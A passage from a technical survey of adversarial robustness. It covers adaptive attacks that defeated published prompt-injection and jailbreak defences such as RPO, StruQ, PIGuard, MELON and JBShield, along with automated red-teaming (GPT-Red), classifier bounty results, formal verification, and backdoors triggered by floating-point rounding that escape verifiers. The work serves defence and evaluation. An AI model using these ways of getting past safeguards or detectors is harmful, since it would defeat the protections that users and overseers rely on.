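| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | mark trusted text, repeat the user's request, or add a protective instruction |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | train the model on examples of attacks |
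| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | use a separate classifier to flag suspicious text |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel, MELON | run a hidden test that an injection should disturb |

Most of the original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero. Such evaluations typically replay a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models, or run a general-purpose optimiser without adapting it to the defence. The best-known optimiser, GCG, adapts gradient attacks from image research to text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token cannot change by a small amount. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to suggest replacement tokens, then tests them. With its original settings, it takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on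 language models unreliable and used GCG against only one defence, RPO.

They relied mainly on three other kinds of attacker. The first was a language model trained by reinforcement learning to propose text that worked, and it was given the part of each paper that explained the defence. The second was an automated search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attacks so far, using up to 800 queries per goal. The third was a group of more than 500 people who competed for $20,000 in prizes.

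The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model do a different task from the one assigned, with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

Nasr and colleagues tested the other eight defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks and some of the text it reads contains an injection. MetaSecAlign is itself a language model, and its designers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's static attacks. The search attack reached 96%. The remaining seven defences can protect any model. These are the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

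| Added defence | Static attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
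| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard would have appeared perfect if tested only with the static attack. That attack could not have shown whether any defence worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, because it never succeeded even when the model had no defence. The search attack succeeded on 75% of goals against the same undefended model.

An attack can be stronger because it searches more thoroughly or because the attacker knows more about the defence, and the results for MELON also roughly separate these two effects. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions. On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the static attack succeeded 23% of the time. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew its design, so most of the gain in this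 case came from the more thorough search.

These figures cannot be used to rank all twelve defences, because the tests used different benchmarks and attacks. Success rates also depend on the base model. With PIGuard, the search attack succeeded 71% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 49% on GPT-5 Mini, so a rate measured on one model is weak evidence of how the same defence will perform on its successor.

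### People and automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search attack in 29 of the contest's scenarios. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. However, the search ran only once per scenario, while up to several hundred people tried each one. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

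Most individual submissions failed, even in scenarios that someone eventually solved. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. At those rates, an attacker would need about 9 attempts on average without MELON and 250 with it. But the rates are noisy. In another scenario, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard. A filter that only blocks text should not make attacks easier, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how often they resubmitted attacks that worked. The contest encouraged resubmission by rewarding the shortest successful text.

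### JBShield and its replacement

JBShield is a defence against jailbreaks. Its designers tested it against adaptive attacks and reported that none succeeded on the open model Llama-3-8B. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) points out that the designers neither described those attacks in detail nor released code for them.

JBShield examines the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. It gives each prompt one score for resembling harmful requests and another for resembling known jailbreaks. It flags the prompt only if both scores are high, so an attacker has to lower only one of them.

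Derya and Sunar tested this on the same model with 100 harmful requests. An attack that weakened only the model's tendency to refuse rarely got past the detector, with a success rate of 6.1%. An attack aimed only at the detector succeeded 50% of the time, and one with both aims succeeded 53.4% of the time. These percentages leave out requests for which the attack produced no candidate prompt. Out of all 100 requests, the last two attacks each succeeded on 47. JBShield has a second part, which adjusts the activations to steer the model away from harmful answers. With that part switched on, the combined attack succeeded on 27 requests.

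Recalibrating the detector with more or fewer examples did not fix it. The combined attack's success rate stayed between 44% and 64%.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification, or RTV. It measures how closely the activations align with a direction associated with refusal, at three layers and five token positions. This gives each prompt a list f of 15 numbers. RTV compares the list with those of ordinary harmless prompts and ordinary harmful ones, using the Mahalanobis distance

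d = √( (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) )

where μ is a group's average and Σ describes how its members vary. A prompt far from both groups counts as an attack. Directly harmful requests pass this test, because the model's own training should make it refuse them.

With a threshold that flags about 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 test prompts made to attack JBShield. Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design. Their best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many steps on average as the attack on JBShield.

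RTV looks more robust than JBShield, but the evidence comes only from attacks by RTV's own designers on one model. Their attacks stopped after 600 steps. Successful attacks took only 181 steps on average, which suggests that a longer search might not find many more. A different attack might find more, however, and the formula printed for this one does not match the text's description of its aim. Derya and Sunar also cite work by Bailey and colleagues, who fooled other detectors that use the Mahalanobis distance, though with more direct access to the model's inputs.

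RTV is also weaker than JBShield against some existing attacks. RTV caught 58% and JBShield caught 77% of prompts from PAIR, which uses a language model to write natural-sounding jailbreaks. But RTV needs no examples of attacks for calibration, while JBShield needs 30 of each type.

### Automated attackers for testing and training

Human effort limits how often researchers can run adaptive tests, but software is taking over part of the work. In early 2025, AutoAdvExBench found that agents could break some published image defences but failed on most. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents with full access to the target models designed attacks that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods, mostly by recombining them. The paper argues that every new defence should face at least this kind of test.

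Developers can also use automated attackers for training. Nasr and colleagues compare the training-based defences they studied with early work on images, where training on a fixed set of attacks did not protect against new ones. The image networks that stayed robust had trained on fresh attacks against their current parameters. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach at OpenAI, mainly for prompt injection. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, trained alongside a varied group of defending models, using roughly as much computing as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model. It earned a reward for each valid attack that succeeded. The defenders earned rewards for resisting attacks and for completing the user's task, so they could not do well by refusing everything.

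OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. In scenarios kept out of training, GPT-Red succeeded against the finished model less than 4% of the time. This test left out the separate safeguards that surround a deployed model, so attacks on the whole product may succeed less often. Wallace and colleagues also replayed human attacks from a 2025 contest, and all of them failed after a person corrected one grading error. But these attacks were static, since their writers never saw GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could query the model and adapt, but the model had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks. In image experiments, testing a network with the attack used to train it could overstate its robustness by a few points or by nearly all of the measured accuracy.

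More attacks succeeded in harder tests. In one, GPT-5.6 was trained on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested on the stronger half. Across this and other held-out sets, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness "remains far from solved".

GPT-Red also found working attacks in more of the contest's scenarios than the human participants had, whereas Nasr and colleagues found the reverse with their search. The target in this comparison was an older model, GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

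### Filters that raise the attacker's cost

An imperfect filter can still be useful. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can fail, not how much effort it takes to beat. Many real attackers have less time and skill, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks. A provider can also close an account after repeated suspicious requests, so every failed attempt puts the attacker's account at risk.

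Using several filters would greatly increase the number of attempts an attacker needs if the filters failed independently. Three filters that each stop 90% of attempts would then let through only one in 1,000. Real filters are not independent. He et al. found that image detectors tended to miss the same images, and Nasr et al. report that their attacks still worked when they combined several filters. An attacker who learns from each refusal also does better than one who guesses at random.

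On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the PIGuard filter raised the median number of queries for a successful attack from 13 to 46 and stopped 29% of attacks altogether. These figures probably understate the difficulty for an outsider, because the attack had access to the filter's confidence score, which a real service might hide. But PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%, which few users would accept.

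Whether making attacks harder is enough depends on what the attacker needs. An attacker may need only one successful injection to steal a password, but detailed answers to many questions to get help with a weapon. Anthropic's classifier-based safeguards address the second case. Anthropic tests them by seeing whether anyone can find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to every question on a list of forbidden topics.

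*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 active participants tested a prototype in a programme with prizes of up to $15,000, and that none found a universal jailbreak. The paper estimates that they spent 4,720 hours on testing, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The participants knew the system's general design and tried to get it to answer ten questions.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that an updated version was about as robust, but this result came from synthetic attacks, not the human testers. On 10,000 synthetic prompts, the classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty participant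 found one universal jailbreak of the first-generation classifiers.

People spent over 1,700 hours testing the next version of Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's. The new system refused 0.05% of real traffic and used one fortieth of the compute of the baseline classifier.

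Testers spending 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak is good evidence that finding one takes considerable effort, but weaker evidence that none exists. If testers found universal jailbreaks at random and at a constant rate, this result would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one per 570 hours, and a determined group could spend that long. The testers also differed in skill, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* relies on their own reports of how long each attack took to develop.

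The measure is also narrow. An attack does not count as universal if it gets detailed answers to only seven of the eight questions, or if its answers fall short of the scoring guide, which Anthropic based on answers from models without safeguards. The testers could query the defended system but not inspect its classifiers, so the results provide little evidence about an attacker who obtained the classifiers.

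### Limiting what an injection can change

Nasr and colleagues left plan-then-execute systems, in which the model decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text, out of their tests. An injected instruction arrives too late to add an action, so the attack is certain to fail in most of the scenarios the researchers had selected. This protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

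Such systems can handle fewer tasks. An agent that must read an email to find out what to do next cannot fix its plan in advance, because the untrusted text has to influence its actions. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing the designs on tasks of this kind.

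## Proofs of robustness for a given network

A proof of robustness covers every point in a perturbation set, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Each proof concerns one network and one input. If F_y(x′) is the score that the network gives label y at the point x′, the network answers y throughout the set if

F_y(x′) − F_j(x′) > 0 for every x′ in the set and every other label j

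An attack searches for a point where one of these differences is negative, while a proof must show that no such point exists. A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. It is sound if the network is robust whenever the verifier reports that it is, and complete if it never answers "unknown". The methods in this section give deterministic proofs, unlike randomised smoothing, whose guarantees hold only with high probability.

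### Exact verification

A ReLU network is made of weighted sums and ReLU units, and a solver can handle both as constraints. The sums are already linear equations. A ReLU unit receives a number z and outputs h = max(0, z). Suppose z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The solver adds a variable a, which may only be 0 or 1, and requires

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

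These constraints force h to be 0 when a = 0 and to equal z when a = 1. The solver then looks for a point in the perturbation set where a rival label scores at least as high as y. Any such point is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that no such point exists, the network is robust at that input.

The number of 0-or-1 variables makes the problem hard. Thirty of them allow about a billion combinations, and a large network can have many thousands. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) credit Katz and colleagues with proving in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A method that was fast for every network would therefore also give a fast way to solve a large class of other hard problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

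A small construction shows why verification is hard. A network can encode a logic puzzle with true-or-false variables and conditions such as "A or B or not C", using one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so it penalises any input that is neither true nor false. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(C − A − B) is zero exactly when "A or B or not C" holds. The network adds up all these terms, so its output is 0 at some point if the puzzle has a solution and positive everywhere otherwise. A verifier that can always tell whether the output stays positive can therefore solve any such puzzle.

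This describes the worst case, and many networks are easier to verify. If z stays positive over the whole perturbation set, the unit outputs z, and if z stays negative, it outputs 0. Only units whose input can have either sign need a 0-or-1 variable. A larger budget creates more of these units, which helps explain why Wong and colleagues could verify their small MNIST networks at a budget of 0.1 but not at 0.3.

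### Bound propagation

Calculating a range for every number the network produces, layer by layer, takes less computation than finding the exact minimum. The simplest version of this approach, interval bound propagation, keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each number.

Consider a network with two inputs and two ReLU units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), output = h₂ − h₁ − 0.1

The network answers "yes" when the output is positive. At the input (1, 0.2), h₁ is 0.8, h₂ is 1.2 and the output is 0.3. An attacker may change each input by up to 0.1, so x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The intervals are then:

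| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| h₂ | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Output, from the intervals | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Output, true range | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The lowest output the intervals allow is 1.0 − 1.0 − 0.1 = −0.1, so the proof fails. But no input produces this value, because h₂ is 1.0 only when x₁ is 0.9, and h₁ is 1.0 only when x₁ is 1.1. Replacing h₁ and h₂ with intervals discards the fact that both depend on the same x₁. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls this the dependency problem.

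Linear bound propagation avoids it by keeping each quantity as a formula in the inputs. Both units receive only positive numbers here, so h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂. When the method subtracts one from the other, x₁ cancels:

output = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.1 = 2x₂ − 0.1

Since x₂ is at least 0.1, the output is at least 0.1, and the proof succeeds. In this case the bound is also the exact minimum.

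It is usually not exact when a unit's input can have either sign, because no single linear formula then describes the unit. The method instead encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the range:

ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

The lower line can be α·z for any α between 0 and 1. If the example's input is moved to (0.18, 0.18) with the same budget of 0.1, x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the upper line gives h₁ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. The output is therefore at least 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.2, whose minimum is −0.04. The proof fails again, although the true minimum is 0.06.

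### Branch and bound

A complete verifier can make this proof work by splitting it into two cases. If x₁ − x₂ is positive, h₁ equals x₁ − x₂ and the output is 2x₂ − 0.1, which is at least 0.06. Otherwise, h₁ is 0 and the output is x₁ + x₂ − 0.1, which is also at least 0.06. These cases cover every input, so the network is robust.

Branch and bound does this repeatedly. It first tries to prove the whole problem with bounds that are quick to compute. If that fails, it picks an ambiguous unit, splits the problem in two and tries each half, splitting again where necessary. One successful bound can settle millions of combinations, so the verifier rarely has to list them all. In the worst case the number of subproblems still doubles with every ambiguous unit, and the verifier runs out of time.

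The verifier α,β-CROWN refines this approach by treating the slopes α of the lower lines as adjustable and improving them by gradient ascent to tighten each bound. When it splits a unit, it adds the new condition, such as x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, to the bound calculation for the whole network. It processes many subproblems at the same time on a graphics processor. For small networks, it can also use the exact encoding with 0-or-1 variables. Other verifiers split the range of an input instead of a unit, which works well when there are only a few inputs.

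α,β-CROWN won the most recent verification competition, held in July 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 13 tools and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems in total. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150, so guessing did not pay. Second place went to Vibecheck, whose makers had it written over two months with the coding agent Claude Code. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, came third.

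The benchmarks also show the limits of verification. The VGG16 network has 138 million parameters, but in some of its problems the attacker can change only one pixel. Two vision transformers for CIFAR-10 had only two or three layers and about 60% ordinary accuracy, because their designers made them small enough to verify. The attacker's budget for these networks was 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. The designers also removed images on which robustness was easy to prove or the network was easy to attack, so a tool's success rate on such a benchmark is not the network's certified accuracy.

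The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. A tool therefore receives no penalty for a false proof if no other tool finds a counterexample.

### Lipschitz networks

The methods so far try to prove that a finished network is robust. A third approach is to build the network so that the proof needs almost no calculation.

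Suppose that moving the input by a distance r changes the list of scores by at most L·r, with both distances measured in ℓ2. The number L is called a Lipschitz constant of the network. Let m be the margin, the winning score minus the runner-up's. To change the label, an attacker must close this gap. The smallest change in the scores that does so lowers the winner by m/2 and raises the runner-up by m/2. Its ℓ2 length is

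√( (m/2)² + (m/2)² ) = m/√2

A change of that length requires the input to move by at least m/(√2·L), so the label cannot change within the radius

r = m / (√2 · L)

The network produces the margin whenever it classifies an image, so if L is known, the certificate costs one ordinary run of the network.

A large margin guarantees little robustness unless the Lipschitz constant L is small. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but an ℓ2 change of about 0.07 reduced it to zero. By the formula, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100. A network built to have L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

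Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the individual layers always gives an upper bound on L. If each of 20 layers can at most double a distance, the product is about a million, and the certified radius is practically zero. The true constant may be far smaller, because the changes that one layer stretches most are seldom the ones that the next layer stretches most. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls numerical bounds of this kind vacuous for standard pretrained networks.

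Lipschitz networks therefore use layers that never increase a distance. These layers usually use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input and so preserve every distance. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is then 1, which is close or equal to the network's true Lipschitz constant. Designers can encourage orthogonality with a penalty during training, which achieves it only approximately, or use a formula that turns any set of parameters into an orthogonal matrix. A newer method changes the optimiser so that each training step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

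*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales the last approach to two billion parameters. Image networks normally use convolutions, which combine each pixel with its neighbours. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it merely shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore drops convolutions and instead shifts some channels by one position and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices. In place of ReLU, it takes the absolute value of some channels, which cannot increase a distance either.

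The attention layers in transformers do not fit this scheme because their standard form has no finite Lipschitz constant. Some modified versions have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Certified training

Networks trained in the ordinary way usually have tiny certified radii, even with a good verifier. Certified training puts the bound into the training objective. For any image,

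loss at the attacked image ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from the bounds

Adversarial training lowers the quantity on the left, which can fall because the attack has become weaker, as it did in catastrophic overfitting. Certified training lowers the quantity on the right. With intervals, this is the usual loss, calculated from the lowest possible score for the true label and the highest possible score for every other label. No attack is used to calculate it, so it cannot fall because an attack has become weaker.

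Training with looser bounds can work better than training with tighter ones, partly because the network can change during training so that a loose bound becomes tight. In the worked example, the intervals failed because x₁ entered twice and cancelled out. A network that computes ReLU(2x₂) − 0.1 gives the same output on every image in the perturbation set around (1, 0.2), and its interval bound is exactly 0.1. Training on intervals therefore favors this network over the original.

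The other reason is that tighter bounds can be harder to optimise. Suppose a ReLU unit's input z ranges from −1 to u. A common rule sets the slope of the lower line to 0 if the range extends further below zero than above, and to 1 otherwise. At u = 0.99, this gives the unit's output a lower bound of 0. At u = 1.01, the lower line is z itself, and the bound drops to −1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore make the bound jump, and the gradient doesn't reflect that jump. The interval bound stays at 0 throughout. Interval bounds also take only about as much computation as running the network twice.

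Keeping intervals narrow through many layers restricts the network. It discourages large weights and useful cancellations, which can lower ordinary accuracy. Some designers therefore use the interval loss sparingly. One of the two vision transformers in the competition was trained mainly on PGD attacks, with an added interval loss weighted at 0.01. Once training has ended, a tighter bound is always at least as good as a looser one for verifying the network.

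For Lipschitz networks, L is fixed, so training only has to enlarge the margins. One loss function is

max(0, √2·L·ε − m)

where m is the true label's score minus the highest other score. The loss is zero once an image is correctly classified with a certified radius of at least ε. Another method, GloRo, adds an extra label that wins whenever the radius is smaller than ε, and then trains the network in the usual way to prefer the true label.

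### Certified accuracy in 2026

Hu and colleagues published these results for LipNeXt in January 2026. All radii are ℓ2 distances on a 0–1 scale:

| Dataset | Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 (0.28) | 68.6% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 41.2% | 57.0% |
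| ImageNet | 1 | 22.4% | 41.0% |

These results were higher than those of all the earlier Lipschitz networks in their comparison. The three CIFAR-10 rows are for one network with 512 million parameters. The ImageNet rows are for two networks, each trained for its own radius, and training for the larger radius lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 points.

A smaller network can be more accurate than a larger one at one radius but less accurate at others. Among networks trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images, an older design called AOL had the highest certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255, at 49.0% compared with 43.3% for LipNeXt. But its ordinary accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 85.0% for LipNeXt.

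More training data and larger networks both raise certified accuracy. Adding generated images to the training set raised the certified accuracy of one LipNeXt network at radius 108/255 from 43.3% to 54.9%. According to Brau and colleagues, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size takes twice as much new data as the last. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

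Hu and colleagues did not report attacks on these networks, so the best available upper bound on robust accuracy is ordinary accuracy. For the CIFAR-10 network at radius 36/255, robust accuracy is between 81.7% and 92.7%. Attacks at the same radius would probably narrow that range, as they did for the small MNIST networks of Wong and colleagues, where the bounds from attacks and proofs differed by less than a percentage point.

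The RobustBench record of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so it is not a suitable comparison. An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74 to cover that budget, as calculated earlier, and the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the table is about a quarter of that. Robustness remains much harder to prove at the budgets most attack papers use than at the radii in the table.

### Rounding errors and deployed code

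All of these proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, the answer is 1.

Rounding can make a verifier wrong about the network it analyses. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presented efficient ways to find cases in which two verifiers gave false guarantees. A verifier can prevent some of these errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its ranges always contain the real-number result.

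Szász and colleagues show that even this is not enough, because the program in use computes something slightly different from the real-number function. Its result depends on the precision and the order of addition. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to ω = 2⁵³ gives ω. Adding 512 ones together, then adding ω and subtracting it again, gives 512. Starting from ω, adding the ones individually and then subtracting ω gives 0, because each addition leaves ω unchanged. Graphics processors add in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and the number of images they process together, and the order can vary from run to run.

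To show the consequences, Szász and colleagues hid sums like these in an MNIST network. When a sum differs from its normal value, it switches on a backdoor that makes the network misclassify. Unlike the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, this one is triggered by how the machine runs the network, not by the input. One network had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, running on a graphics processor, had 0.11% accuracy when it classified images one at a time and 98.11% when it classified ten at a time.

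Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations, including several versions of CROWN. All ten caught the easiest of the backdoors triggered by the order of addition but missed the hardest one and the one triggered by precision. The hardest backdoor never activated in the eight environments they tried, but nothing guarantees that it would stay inactive in others.

These networks were designed to be malicious. In an honestly trained network, rounding usually changes the scores very little, so it matters mainly for inputs close to a decision boundary. But Szász and colleagues cite a 2025 study that produced adversarial inputs just by changing the order of operations. Their own results suggest a partial remedy, because interval bounds do hold for the deployed network if it always uses the same order of operations and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding.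 Someone who buys a network and runs it on different hardware loses this guarantee.

The competition's organisers have faced the same problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another could "refute" it with a point just outside the set. Since 2026, the input must meet the limits exactly, and the organisers recompute the output with a fixed version of the software. If the output misses its limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that these rules make borderline cases reproducible but don't settle the right answer.

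Certification code can also contain ordinary mistakes. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who wrote a certifier for Lipschitz networks and used a program to check its correctness. In the process, they found exploitable flaws in GloRo's reference code. In one demonstration, that code certified a network as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although the network had many adversarial examples within that distance.

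The power method, a common way to estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant, carries a similar risk. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an estimate that is too small. If the true constant is 1 and the estimate is 0.8, every certified radius is 25% too large. LipNeXt avoids this estimate, but its matrices are orthogonal only up to small numerical errors. It uses a shortened formula for each training step and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data. Brau and colleagues point out that whether its certificates are valid therefore depends on the arithmetic used in training as well as in certification.

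### New inputs

Certified accuracy is measured on a fixed set of test images, but it is also a good estimate for new images from the same source. With 10,000 test images and a certified accuracy of 81.7%, the sampling error is about 0.8 percentage points either way. The estimate is statistical and no longer applies if the images come from a different camera or show unfamiliar objects.

A Lipschitz network can also compute a radius for a new image, but nobody can prove that its prediction is correct without the true label. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable. If the network misclassifies an image, it gives the same wrong label throughout the certified ball. The predicted label can also be right for the original image but wrong for an altered version whose meaning has changed, as with the edited MNIST digits discussed earlier.

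In use, the system receives the attacked image, not the original. Suppose an attacker can move an image by up to 36/255. If the received image has a certified radius of at least 36/255, the original lies within that radius, so the attack has not changed the label. But an attack can reduce the radius by as much as it moves the image, so the original needs a radius of at least 72/255 to guarantee that 36/255 remains. On CIFAR-10, the LipNeXt network keeps the correct label under any such attack for at least 81.7% of test images, but only 68.6% also have a guarantee that the system can confirm the label is unchanged.

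Zhang and colleagues use the same reasoning to detect attacks. An image that has just crossed a decision boundary must still be near it, so its margin is small. If L is known, rejecting every image with a small enough margin catches every successful attack within the budget. For ordinary pretrained networks, they estimate L near each image, and the proof holds only where the estimate is large enough. On one CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected all the tested attacks within the budget, with a proof for 62% to 82% of them. But at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of ordinary images, though adversarial training of the network reduced this to 32.2%.

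When a network has few inputs, a proof need not start from test examples. One competition benchmark uses a six-input neural network that steers a simulated quadrotor. The task is to prove that the controller is stable throughout a region of possible states, including untested ones. For photographs, no one can specify the region that contains every picture of a cat, so verifiers have to work with small balls around individual images.

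## Randomised smoothing: from accuracy under noise to a worst-case guarantee

Unlike the proofs in the previous section, which depend on a network's internal design, randomised smoothing needs only the network's predictions on noisy copies of an image, so it works with any network that one can run. Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise is a poor test of an ordinary network, which makes it surprising that smoothing works. It avoids the problem by replacing the original classifier with a vote over the predictions on the noisy copies.

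Let f be any classifier, called the base model. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often when noise is added to the image:

g(x) = the label c with the highest Pr[ f(x + η) = c ]

The noise η is Gaussian, which means that every pixel value gets its own independent, normally distributed change with standard deviation σ. Suppose f gives label A to noisy copies of x with probability at least pA, and gives every other label with probability at most pB, where pB is smaller than pA. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g then returns A at every point closer to x than the ℓ2 distance

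R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 2.33 for p = 0.99 and −2.33 for p = 0.01.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or 1.16. No attack up to that size can change the vote, even if the attacker knows everything about f. The noise is much larger than the attacks it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, its typical ℓ2 length is σ√3,072, or about 28.

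Dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d, as in the earlier conversion between distances, gives an ℓ∞ radius of about 5.3/255 on a CIFAR-10 image. On a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, the same ℓ2 radius guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.8/255.

### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose there are two labels and the attack δ is fixed. We know only that f outputs A on 99% of the noisy copies of x, and we want to find how far that share could fall on noisy copies of x + δ.

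The worst possible f puts its 1% of other answers where they will count most after the move, at points that noise around x + δ produces much more often than noise around x does. How much more often depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and A's share of the vote at x + δ is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

where Φ reverses Φ⁻¹. In the example, this share falls from 99% to 91% after a move of 0.5, to 63% after a move of 1.0, and to 50% at 1.16. Any other base model with the same 99% keeps at least these shares. Two earlier papers had proved smaller radii for the same method. Cohen and colleagues showed that theirs cannot be improved without knowing more about f, because beyond R the worst f really does lose the vote.

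A related result explains the formula for more than two labels. Perturbing the input by δ changes Φ⁻¹ of a label's share of the vote by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ. After smoothing, this transformed share therefore has a known Lipschitz constant, 1/σ, for any network. The winner's value can fall by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ and the runner-up's can rise by at most the same amount, so the winner stays ahead as long as 2‖δ‖₂/σ is smaller than the initial gap between them.

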